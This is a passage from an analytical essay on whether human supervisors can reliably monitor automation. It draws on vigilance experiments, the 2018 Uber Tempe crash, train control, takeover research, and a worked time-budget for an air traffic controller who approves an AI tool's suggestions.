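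"Impossible" is therefore too strong, since participants still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps after two hours. But a safeguard that misses about a quarter of events is a poor one, and the participants missed that many even though they had no other task.

Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone, whose work the Potomac investigators cited, used a task closer to air traffic control in *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload* (1988). They had 48 students watch 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. When three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, the students always noticed, in about nine seconds on average. At other times, two aircraft on the same flight path had the same altitude, which the students could discover only by comparing the labels. The average time to notice this rose from 19.8 seconds in the first half hour to 28.8 in the last. Each pair stayed at the same altitude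 for up to 90 seconds, but the share of pairs that students missed rose from 4 percent in the first hour to 13 percent in the second.

The researchers also filmed the students' faces and had complete footage for 40 of the missed events. In 39 of these, the student was scanning the screen with open eyes. A camera that checked only whether a supervisor was facing the display would not have detected a problem.

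The participants were students, so working controllers might do better. On the other hand, events occurred about every 200 seconds, far more often than serious failures in a mature system. The result for the three Xs is encouraging for alarm design because it suggests that even tired people respond to a signal they do not have to work out.

### When the automation usually works

Neither experiment gave participants an automated aid that they might come to trust too much. Thackray and Touchstone looked for this automation complacency in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989) and found little of it. Twenty students had an aid that pointed out pairs of aircraft at the same altitude, and another 20 had no aid. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs in each two-hour session. Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 pairs it missed, and students without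 it caught 36 of the same 40.

The aid slowed the students down at first. They took 28.2 seconds on average to find the first pair it missed, compared with 14.1 seconds for those working without it. Near the end of the session, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Thackray and Touchstone had expected dependence on the aid to grow over time instead. They suggest that the students took their role as a backup seriously, and warn that two hours in a laboratory cannot show how people will treat an aid that almost never fails.

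Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found a much larger effect in 1993, when they gave people more to do. Their participants had to keep a moving target centred and manage an aircraft's fuel by hand, while automation watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. For some participants, the automation corrected a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 or about 56 percent, while for others it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Over four half-hour sessions, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about 82 percent for those whose automation varied.

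When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected the failures well regardless of how reliable the automation was. Thackray and Touchstone probably found so little complacency because their students had only one display to watch. People with other work to do stop checking a machine that performs consistently, even if its performance is mediocre.

A supervisor may be sensible to check automation less often, since someone with two tasks that need constant attention and a third that usually runs without help should spend less time on the third. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out in 2000 that researchers can call people complacent only if they check less often than the best strategy would require. But an overloaded supervisor whose best strategy is to check the automation rarely will still miss many of its failures, and so cannot be relied on as the safeguard.

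### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving software, and an operator sat at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator:

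| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Follows its planned route at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
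| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer left |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The early detection did not help because the software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's later simulation, revised software classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

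The lack of emergency braking was deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger, so the software waited one second after identifying an emergency. During that second, the software could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert her. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within its braking limits. It could not avoid this collision within those limits, so it sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

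The one-second wait may have mattered less than those limits. The speeds in the NTSB's table imply that braking at the software's maximum strength from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph. But the software also restricted how quickly braking could build up, and with that restriction the car would still have been doing about 35 mph.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest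 in the result, but a British research centre also found in track tests that the standard car could avoid a dummy pedestrian or slow down substantially.

Volvo's braking was off and Uber's was restricted, so the car depended on the operator in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Prosecutors later charged the operator.

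A supporter of human monitoring could object that Tempe proves little about vigilance. Mackworth's participants were trying to see the double jumps, while this operator broke a company rule. Uber rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown her phone use, and stricter enforcement might have kept her eyes on the road. But even Uber's infrequent checks found 18 operators who had broken the rule in the 11 months to February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine.

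The working conditions also made distraction likely. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism would apply to that label alone, but the NTSB also documents a repetitive task, little supervision and a phone within reach.

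### Removing the second operator

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

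The change gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road, though she was not using the tablet before the crash. It also removed someone who might have seen the danger or reminded her to watch. A second operator absorbed in the laptop could have missed Herzberg too. But streaming a show for the whole trip would have been harder beside a colleague, so a second person might have helped even without seeing the danger.

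When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second operator and added a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second wait and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Holders of the fourth view would value the changes to the car most, because those still work when both people miss the danger.

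### Protections that act by themselves

Some automatic protections control the vehicle directly, while others give a clear instruction to a driver or pilot:

| Protection | Trigger | Automatic action | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | A train is about to pass a limit | Applies the brakes | Nothing |
| Automatic emergency braking | Sensors detect an obstacle ahead | Applies the brakes | Nothing |
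| Onboard collision avoidance | Two aircraft are converging | Tells the pilots to climb or descend | Usually, follow the instruction |
| Runway status lights | Surface tracking shows that a runway is in use | Turns on red lights | Stop |

All four bypass an overloaded controller, but the last two still depend on a person to respond. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of the onboard system, and at LaGuardia the fire truck passed the red lights. Some newer Airbus autopilots can fly the avoidance manoeuvre automatically, so the crew does not have to choose between two instructions.

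Congress made positive train control compulsory on many American lines after a collision at Chatsworth, California, in 2008. A commuter train passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people, and the NTSB found that the engineer had been texting. The common version of the system stops a train as follows:

1. A computer on the locomotive stores a map of the line, including speed limits and gradients. It works out the train's position from satellite navigation and the turning of the wheels.
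2. The railway's control centre tells the computer by radio how far the train may go and where crews are working. Equipment beside the track reports the signals and the position of the points.
3. The computer repeatedly calculates how much distance the train needs to stop, based on its speed, weight and length and the slope of the track.
4. If the train is getting too close to a limit, the computer warns the engineer.
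5. If the engineer does not slow down enough, the computer applies the brakes.

A simple version of the stopping distance is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the time before the brakes take hold and *a* the rate at which the train then slows. A train at 80 mph covers 117 feet a second. If its brakes take 10 seconds to act and then slow it by 2 feet per second every second, it needs about 4,600 feet to stop. To give the engineer 15 seconds to respond first, the computer has to sound the warning about 6,400 feet before the limit. This works even if nobody notices the red signal. If the computer cannot establish what a signal is showing, it assumes the most restrictive indication.

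American railways had the system working on all the required lines, some 57,500 miles, by the end of 2020. It is designed to prevent collisions between trains, excessive speed, entry into work zones and movement through points in the wrong position. It does not detect a car stuck on a level crossing. It also relies on information that people enter, so if an overloaded dispatcher cancels a work zone while the crew is still on the track, it will let a train through.

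### Why automatic protection is harder on roads and in the air

A train follows a fixed track, so its computer mainly needs the train's position and the point where it must stop. A car's computer has to recognise whatever is in front of it, so its designers have to balance false alarms against missed dangers, as they do with a conflict alert. A false conflict alert wastes a controller's attention, but a false alarm in a car can cause a crash by making the car brake hard unnecessarily. Other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, although the NTSB does not say how often sudden braking was the reason.

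Another proposal is to require vehicles to reach a safe state without human help. Arizona's rules for driverless testing call such a state a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop after the driving system fails. With this requirement, nobody has to take over within seconds, but the vehicle must first detect the failure. Uber's software reported no sensor or system fault on the night of the crash, so a rule triggered by faults would not have stopped the car.

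Stopping can also create a hazard for others, as it did when Waymo's cars blocked ambulances during the San Francisco outage. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and Bainbridge gives aircraft as an example of a process that somebody or something has to stabilise after a failure. The case for replacing the human backup is therefore weaker in aviation than on a railway.

### Failures that nobody planned for

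People sometimes recover from failures that no designer foresaw. In July 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The manufacturer had thought this so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. The pilots, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, steered by changing the power of the two remaining engines. They crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

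That recovery is famous, but most go unrecorded because no crash follows. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Some operators had presumably braked for a person the software had misjudged, but the NTSB report does not count such recoveries. Comparing the operator's failure in Tempe with a perfect automatic brake leaves out the crashes that other operators prevented.

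In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA argued that the aviation industry studies its rare accidents in detail but collects little information about how people keep ordinary flights safe. To try to correct this imbalance, they interviewed pilots and controllers about routine work and looked for ways to find similar behaviour in observers' reports and flight records. The behaviour included anticipating a problem, monitoring for it, adjusting a plan and learning from what happened.

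Their best-known calculation compares accidents with the malfunctions that pilots manage. In ten years, airlines made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80 percent of those accidents, it was involved in about 310. An earlier study had estimated that crews deal with a malfunction on 20 percent of flights, or 48.8 million flights. Pilots therefore handled about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

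This ratio does not show how many accidents pilots prevented, because many malfunctions are minor and automation could have handled some of the others. If one malfunction in 10,000 would otherwise have ended in an accident, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents, many more than the 310. If the rate was one in a million, they prevented about 49. NASA's argument that official statistics undercount human successes is sound either way, but the size of the benefit depends on this rate, which nobody has measured.

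The research also addresses only part of the vigilance evidence, because a person can be good at solving a problem but poor at detecting it. Airline pilots have other work during a flight, and instruments or alarms often alert them to a malfunction. The crew over Iowa heard the engine fail and had about 44 minutes to experiment with the controls. The participants in the vigilance experiments had to notice a quiet change on a display, and the operator in Tempe would have had a few seconds to notice that the software had misread a pedestrian while appearing to work normally.

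The NASA results are consistent with Bainbridge's conclusion that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure. Her argument and NASA's both support giving people problems that are obvious and leave them time to think, and using automatic protection against dangers that develop in seconds.

Neither body of evidence gives the success rate of a human monitor in ordinary service. To calculate it, a company would need to count the failures its monitors caught and the ones they missed without harm. Uber's cars recorded what the software detected, when the operator took over and where the operator was looking, so Uber's engineers could have begun this count before the crash.

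## Does automation make people worse at taking over?

Supporters of the fourth view expect a person who has been watching a machine to perform badly when it fails. If they are right, better software will make acting on the second and third views riskier in one respect, because controllers and remote operators will get less practice at the work they may have to take over. Researchers have tested this prediction since the 1990s, mostly on students, and disagree about whether the results apply to professionals.

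### The claimed trade-off

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine performs. It rises when the machine takes on a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or when it performs the same stage with less control by the person. A conflict alert has a low degree of automation, while a system that turns an aircraft unless the controller vetoes the turn has a high one.

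The claim is that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but that when the automation fails, people who had more help perform worse and know less about the situation than people who had less. This second part is the out-of-the-loop problem. Christopher Wickens calls the whole pattern the lumberjack effect, a name explained by the title of his 2021 talk, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*.

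Automation can make controllers worse at taking over and still be a good choice if it reduces the total number of missed conflicts. Suppose a controller working without help misses 1 conflict in 100, and an automated aid misses 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a controller who has come to depend on the aid catches only 30 percent of the conflicts the aid misses, while an alert controller would catch 90 percent. In 100,000 conflicts, the unaided controller misses 1,000. The aid misses 100, of which the dependent controller misses 70 and the alert controller would miss 10. Dependence multiplies the missed conflicts by seven, but the total is still far lower than without the aid.

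More generally, an aid reduces missed conflicts if:

*pm* < *u*

Here *p* is the share of conflicts the aid misses, *m* is the share of those that the controller misses too, and *u* is the share an unaided controller misses. With *m* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.01, the aid has to miss fewer than 1.4 percent of conflicts to be safer than no aid. If it missed 2 percent, 1,400 conflicts in 100,000 would go unnoticed, compared with 1,000 without the aid. Takeover experiments estimate *m*, so determining which arrangement is safer also requires knowing how often the aid fails.

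### Experiments with students and controllers

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had students make navigation decisions by hand, share them with a computer adviser, or leave them entirely to the computer. When the adviser failed, participants who had depended on it took longer to decide than those who had been working by hand. Their situation awareness had also been lower, though less so if they had kept part of the decision. Depending on the adviser did not reduce the workload they reported. Skills can hardly have faded within one session, and Endsley and Kiris attributed the effect to the change from working out a decision to passively receiving one.

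In a 2001 experiment, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman had experienced controllers either direct simulated traffic or only monitor it while pilots kept their own aircraft apart. In heavy traffic, the controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored. No machine failed in the experiment, so it is evidence about the effect of giving up control, and only indirectly about recovering from a breakdown.

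Four years later, Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave 20 controllers an aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better with the aid than without it when it was reliable. They tended to do better without it when it was unreliable, but a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in seven if the aid had no effect (*p* = 0.14). Metzger and Parasuraman still thought the result mattered for safety. The controllers always used the unreliable aid last, when they were most practiced with the simulation, so the order may have hidden some of the harm.

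### Combining 18 experiments

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is:

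τ = (*C* − *D*) / *P*

*P* is the number of pairs of conditions. *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, and *D* the number in which it scored lower. An experiment that compares manual work, an alert and automatic advice has three pairs. If performance after a failure was worse in the more automated condition of every pair, tau is −1. If it was worse in two pairs and better in one, tau is −0.33. Onnasch and colleagues treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. Their averages were:

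| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

A breakdown here means that the automation stopped completely and the operator had to do by hand what it had been doing reliably. The averages measure how consistent the effects were, not how large. An experiment could score −1 whether more automation delayed every takeover by half a second or by ten seconds.

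Six of the 12 experiments found that workload fell as automation increased, four found no effect, and two found a strong increase, perhaps because using and checking the automation added work.

The situation awareness result is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the experiments tested awareness directly, with methods such as SAGAT, but Onnasch and colleagues also counted certain errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. This comes close to the circular argument that Flach described.

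Six experiments compared automation that only informs people with automation that also recommends or takes an action, and their result has the clearest consequences for design. Tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people understand a situation better when they have to choose the action themselves. On the second view, this would be a reason to welcome conflict alerts but be wary of AI agents that propose instructions. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from those two alone. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

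Onnasch and colleagues found no safe level of automation, although Endsley and Kiris's results had suggested that a medium level could avoid the problem. On average, each increase in automation seemed to add some risk at takeover, with the largest rise in risk where the machine began to choose actions.

### Professionals in a realistic control room

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that designers should apply these results to complex workplaces. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Of the four, only Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and colleagues had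 scored it as showing no effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which eight crews of three licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure tool with four settings, from manual to highly automated. In each scenario, a valve stuck open. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with the valve, and their workload did not change. Their situation awareness, as the researchers measured it, improved.

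However, Jamieson and Skraaning's slides presenting the data, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), show that the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation. That effect was statistically much clearer than the rise in situation awareness, which only just reached the usual threshold for significance.

The slides also cover three other simulator studies. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help when something failed. Plant experts found 17 episodes in which the operators had probably lost track. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these episodes and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In a French study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Its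 participants were mostly engineers and worked alone rather than in crews.

In the remaining study, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to use simulator records to reproduce how three experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. They counted how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators took over from them manually. Depending on the formula, almost any scenario could come out as highly automated. Similarly, several airlines taught pilots a fixed ladder of automation levels, then dropped it because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations. A prediction based on the degree of automation is of little use to a designer if nobody can tell which of two real workplaces is more automated.

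### The replies

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that only the valve failed in the valve experiment. The automation, a procedure tool, kept working and may have helped the crews deal with the failure. In a proper test, the tool would have stopped or recommended a wrong step.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that this definition of failure is too narrow. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, faulty sensor data triggered an automatic system that did what it was programmed to do. Few pilots would say the automation had worked. This is a fair criticism of experiments in which an aid switches off, but it does not answer the objection to the valve experiment, because a crew dealing with a stuck valve still has a working tool. When a tool gives a wrong instruction,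 the crew first has to notice that it is wrong.

Wickens and colleagues also question how the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and by the time of the ratings the crew had probably worked out what was wrong. In experiments on nuclear emergency procedures, Tao found the opposite, with better performance and lower workload at a high level of automation but reduced situation awareness.

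Researchers disagree about how much awareness scores reveal about performance. Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma (2024) cite work by Bakdash and colleagues that found only weak correlations between the two. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) dismisses their argument as cherry-picked. Either way, an experiment on takeovers should measure the takeover directly, even if it also measures awareness.

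The small number of crews is a more serious weakness. With eight crews, a comparison of two settings has an 80 percent chance of reaching statistical significance only if the average effect is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. If more automation delayed crews by 30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the experiment would usually fail to detect the delay, even though it could be dangerous. Some of the earlier studies of non-students were even smaller. One had six participants, and another had three at each level of automation. In both, performance tended to be worse with high automation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

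In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They see no reason to disregard results that show no effect, and suspect that any effect outside the laboratory is very small. Eight crews are not enough to distinguish a very small effect from a moderate one, but supporters of the lumberjack effect have not shown a large one among professionals either. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real workplaces is unresolved.

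Accident records show that experienced operators can also lose track of what an automated system is doing. Valerie Gawron compiled 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents in 2019, and by Endsley's count, 58 percent of them involved crews who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. As with the control-room accidents, the list leaves out flights in which the crew took over successfully.

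### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have studied takeovers most intensively in cars. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it approaches a hazard, such as a broken-down vehicle, then sounds a takeover request. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request until the driver first brakes or turns the wheel by more than a small threshold.

Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found average takeover times from under a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover, and when the warning included a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at another task. In a simulator study without time pressure, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) found that individual drivers' times ranged from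 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car that always allowed ten seconds would give most drivers enough time, but not the slowest ones.

Drivers who take over quickly may do so badly. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those given five seconds acted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Judged only by takeover time, a driver who turns the wheel after 1.5 seconds and swerves into a car in the next lane would look twice as good as one who spends 3 seconds checking the mirror and then changes lanes safely.

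Warning designs involve a similar trade-off. Research reviewed by Wang and colleagues found that a vibrating seat shortens drivers' reaction times but can make their steering less stable. Two-stage warnings, which prepare the driver before asking for a takeover, improved awareness and reduced stress compared with a single alert. Drivers also take longer to regain steady control than to start moving the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 40 seconds to stabilise their steering.

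Automation also frees attention, and the effect on awareness depends on how drivers use that attention. Drivers who watch the road can notice more than they would while driving, but the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) concludes that awareness deteriorates when they turn to other tasks. In partly automated cars, the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of these cars found a marked increase in glances away from the road while others did not.

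Takeover requests make the task easier than it was in Tempe, where the operator had no useful warning. When Kanaan and Donmez (2024) classified the failures in driving experiments, they found only two studies in which the automation failed because of a fault elsewhere in the system, as it did on the 737 MAX. Driving researchers have therefore learned much more about how people respond to a warning than about how they notice a failure without one.

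The times also come from people who were sitting in the car. A remote driver may know nothing about the road until the camera views appear, so they may need longer.

### Why the results differ

Jamieson and Skraaning prefer expertise as the explanation. A nuclear operator knows how the plant normally behaves and can often tell from one odd reading that something is wrong, while a student with a few hours' training depends on the aid to point it out. But results from novices are not always misleading. Researchers at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, ran three large experiments with novices on control-room tasks and then validated the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Tasks in such experiments must be simple enough for novices to learn, so the validation does not cover the most complex work.

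Surprise is probably at least as important. In the valve experiment, each crew faced four scenarios with a stuck valve, so from the second onwards they may have been looking for one. Participants often miss the first failure of an automated system and do much better with later ones, so an experiment that averages over ten failures mostly measures how people perform once they know the aid can fail. A controller whose aid has worked for a year is more like a participant facing the first failure.

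Most experiments also spread failures at random, so participants can learn only how often the aid fails. Working controllers can pick up on the conditions in which it tends to fail, such as thunderstorms or changes to a flight's plan, and may watch it more closely then. This could make them better at taking over than laboratory results suggest, but only for failures they have learned to expect.

Short experiments, by contrast, underestimate the problem if Bainbridge is right that controllers' skills fade. A session of an hour or two can show the effect of passive monitoring, but not what happens to a controller's skill after months of accepting the computer's solutions, so these experiments leave her argument largely untested.

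Competing work may matter too, since the participants in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment missed most failures only when they had other tasks. The nuclear crews had no task besides following one procedure. However, Onnasch and colleagues found no difference between experiments with one task and those with several. They had few studies to compare, and a second task in a laboratory may be much less demanding than managing ten other aircraft.

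Recent experiments with AI do not fill these gaps. Project Bluebird graded AI agents that worked without a controller. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation, but in a simulated nuclear emergency procedure. Neither tested whether a controller who has used AI advice for months would notice a bad instruction during a busy half hour.

### An experiment for a working control room

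An experiment to test whether automation makes controllers worse at taking over would need working controllers, an aid they had used at work, and a failure they did not expect. A control centre could randomly assign controllers to one of three groups for six months. One group would work without the aid, another would get warnings of conflicts, and the third would get both warnings and recommended instructions. Each controller would then handle busy traffic from their own sector in a simulator during ordinary refresher training. Partway through, two aircraft would start to converge. The aid would give the second group no warning and would recommend an instruction to the third group that made the conflict worse.

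The researchers would record whether the controller noticed the conflict, how much time was left, and whether the solution kept all the aircraft apart. They would not stop the simulation before the conflict to ask about situation awareness, because the questions could give it away. To separate fading skill from dependence on the aid, they could openly switch the aid off in another session and see how well each controller managed the traffic without it. Testing some controllers after a week and others after six months would show whether either problem grew with time.

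Each controller can be properly surprised only once, so the experiment would need many people. If 90 percent of unaided controllers caught the conflict and only 70 percent of those with recommendations did, each group would need about 62 controllers for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant difference. Detecting a drop from 90 to 80 percent would take about 200 in each group. Each group would then be ten times the size of Metzger and Parasuraman's whole sample, though several large centres could recruit enough controllers together.

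The control centre would also have to log how often the aid missed conflicts or gave bad advice in daily use, to work out whether controllers were safer with it overall.

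## Can an oversight role be designed and tested to work under load?

Comparing groups of controllers could show which kind of automation makes takeovers harder. A control centre that has already chosen its automation needs to know whether the person overseeing it can catch a dangerous failure in time on a busy evening. To find out, the centre first has to write down what it expects that person to do.

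### Specifying the role

The description "monitors the system and intervenes when necessary" fits almost any oversight role and is too vague to test. A testable specification states what the person must detect, who that person is, what information and authority they will have, how quickly they must act, and what other work they will be doing. The other work is the easiest to leave out. For example, the assistant in the Washington tower was there to watch for conflicts, but she normally took notes as well.

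In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a template for such specifications. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough. The template has three layers. In the real-time layer, somebody watches individual outputs and can override them. In the systemic layer, engineers and experienced staff look for patterns of error over days or weeks. In the compliance layer, officials check the arrangement against regulations. For each layer, users of the template fill in the task, the people, their tools and their authority, then describe how those people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

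Separating the layers of oversight can reduce a controller's load. A busy controller only has to reject a bad suggestion, and someone else can work out later why the tool made it.

Gaube and colleagues include air traffic control among their four worked examples, with an AI that predicts flight paths and recommends ways to resolve conflicts. The controllers who use its advice also oversee it in real time, together with their supervisors. They can accept, change or override a recommendation, ask a pilot or colleague to verify it, or turn off part of the system. Gaube and colleagues recognise that this oversight may fail because controllers have too much work, or because it is unclear whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible.

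The example does not establish that controllers have time for the job. It describes monitoring as continuous, but a controller who is talking to one pilot can hardly examine advice about another at the same time. The entry for intervention refers back to the list of decisions, which omits the seconds it takes to reach a pilot and turn an aircraft. Controllers are also supposed to catch the AI's mistakes by comparing its predictions with their own judgement, but they will have little to compare if they let the AI spare them from simulating flight paths in their heads, as intended.

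Co-authors filled in the example themselves, so it is evidence that the template can describe an oversight role, but it doesn't test whether controllers could perform that role. Gaube and colleagues write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control. But the Überlingen controller's workload suggests that people are sometimes given tasks they cannot keep up with, although he was separating aircraft himself rather than overseeing an AI.

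### A time budget

The following role and all its numbers are hypothetical. A tool suggests instructions for the aircraft in one sector, and a supervisor approves each one before the tool sends it to the cockpit.

| Item | Hypothetical specification |
|---|---|
| What to detect | An instruction that will bring two aircraft closer than the required separation |
| Who | One qualified controller, acting as supervisor |
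| Information | Radar display and the tool's list of suggestions |
| Time available | 150 seconds from the first visible sign to loss of separation |
| Authority | Reject any suggestion, speak to any crew, switch off the tool |
| Other duties | Check every suggestion, at 12 seconds each |

The tool suggests a climb, but assumes a faster rate than the aircraft can manage. The suggestion looks reasonable and the supervisor approves it. The aircraft climbs slowly, and the radar display begins to show this 150 seconds before it will come too close to another flight. The supervisor has to notice the slow climb, understand what it will lead to, decide on a remedy and tell a crew. The aircraft then needs time to turn. The role works if:

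*n* + *u* + *d* + *c* + *e* < *T*

These are the times to notice, understand, decide, communicate and take effect, and *T* is the time available. Noticing depends heavily on the other duties. If the supervisor needs 18 seconds of looking at the radar to find the problem, and spends a share *b* of each minute checking suggestions, then:

*n* = 18 / (1 − *b*)

With two suggestions a minute, checking takes 24 seconds of each minute (*b* = 0.4), and the supervisor notices after 30 seconds. With 3.5 a minute, checking takes 42 seconds of each minute (*b* = 0.7), and the supervisor notices after 60 seconds. Most of the other steps also take longer at the peak, because there are more aircraft nearby, fewer clear paths between them and more radio calls.

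| Step | Normal load | Peak load |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Understand | 20 | 30 |
| Decide | 15 | 20 |
| Communicate | 15 | 25 |
| Take effect | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **120** | **175** |
| Time available | 150 | 150 |
| Result | 30 seconds to spare | 25 seconds too late |

The same supervisor, trying equally hard, passes at normal load but fails at the peak. The problem gets worse quickly as load rises further. With 4.5 suggestions a minute, noticing alone would take 180 seconds, and with five the supervisor would never look at the radar. A demonstration at low load would not reveal these failures.

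Even if the average response is fast enough, some responses can be too late. If total response time at normal load is normally distributed with a mean of 120 seconds and a standard deviation of 25, about one response in nine takes longer than the 150 seconds available. The supervisor would need about 178 seconds for 99 percent of responses to be in time. Real detection times probably include more very slow responses than this distribution does, which would increase the time needed.

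Separating the steps also helps to choose a remedy. At LaGuardia, for example, the most important delay was in communicating, and a better alert would not have shortened it.

### Changing the design

A designer can shorten the steps or lengthen the time available, and the tool may be the best place to start. NATS teaches its trainees to give only instructions that stay safe even if nobody speaks to the aircraft again. If the tool had suggested only instructions of this kind, the slow climb would not have created a conflict.

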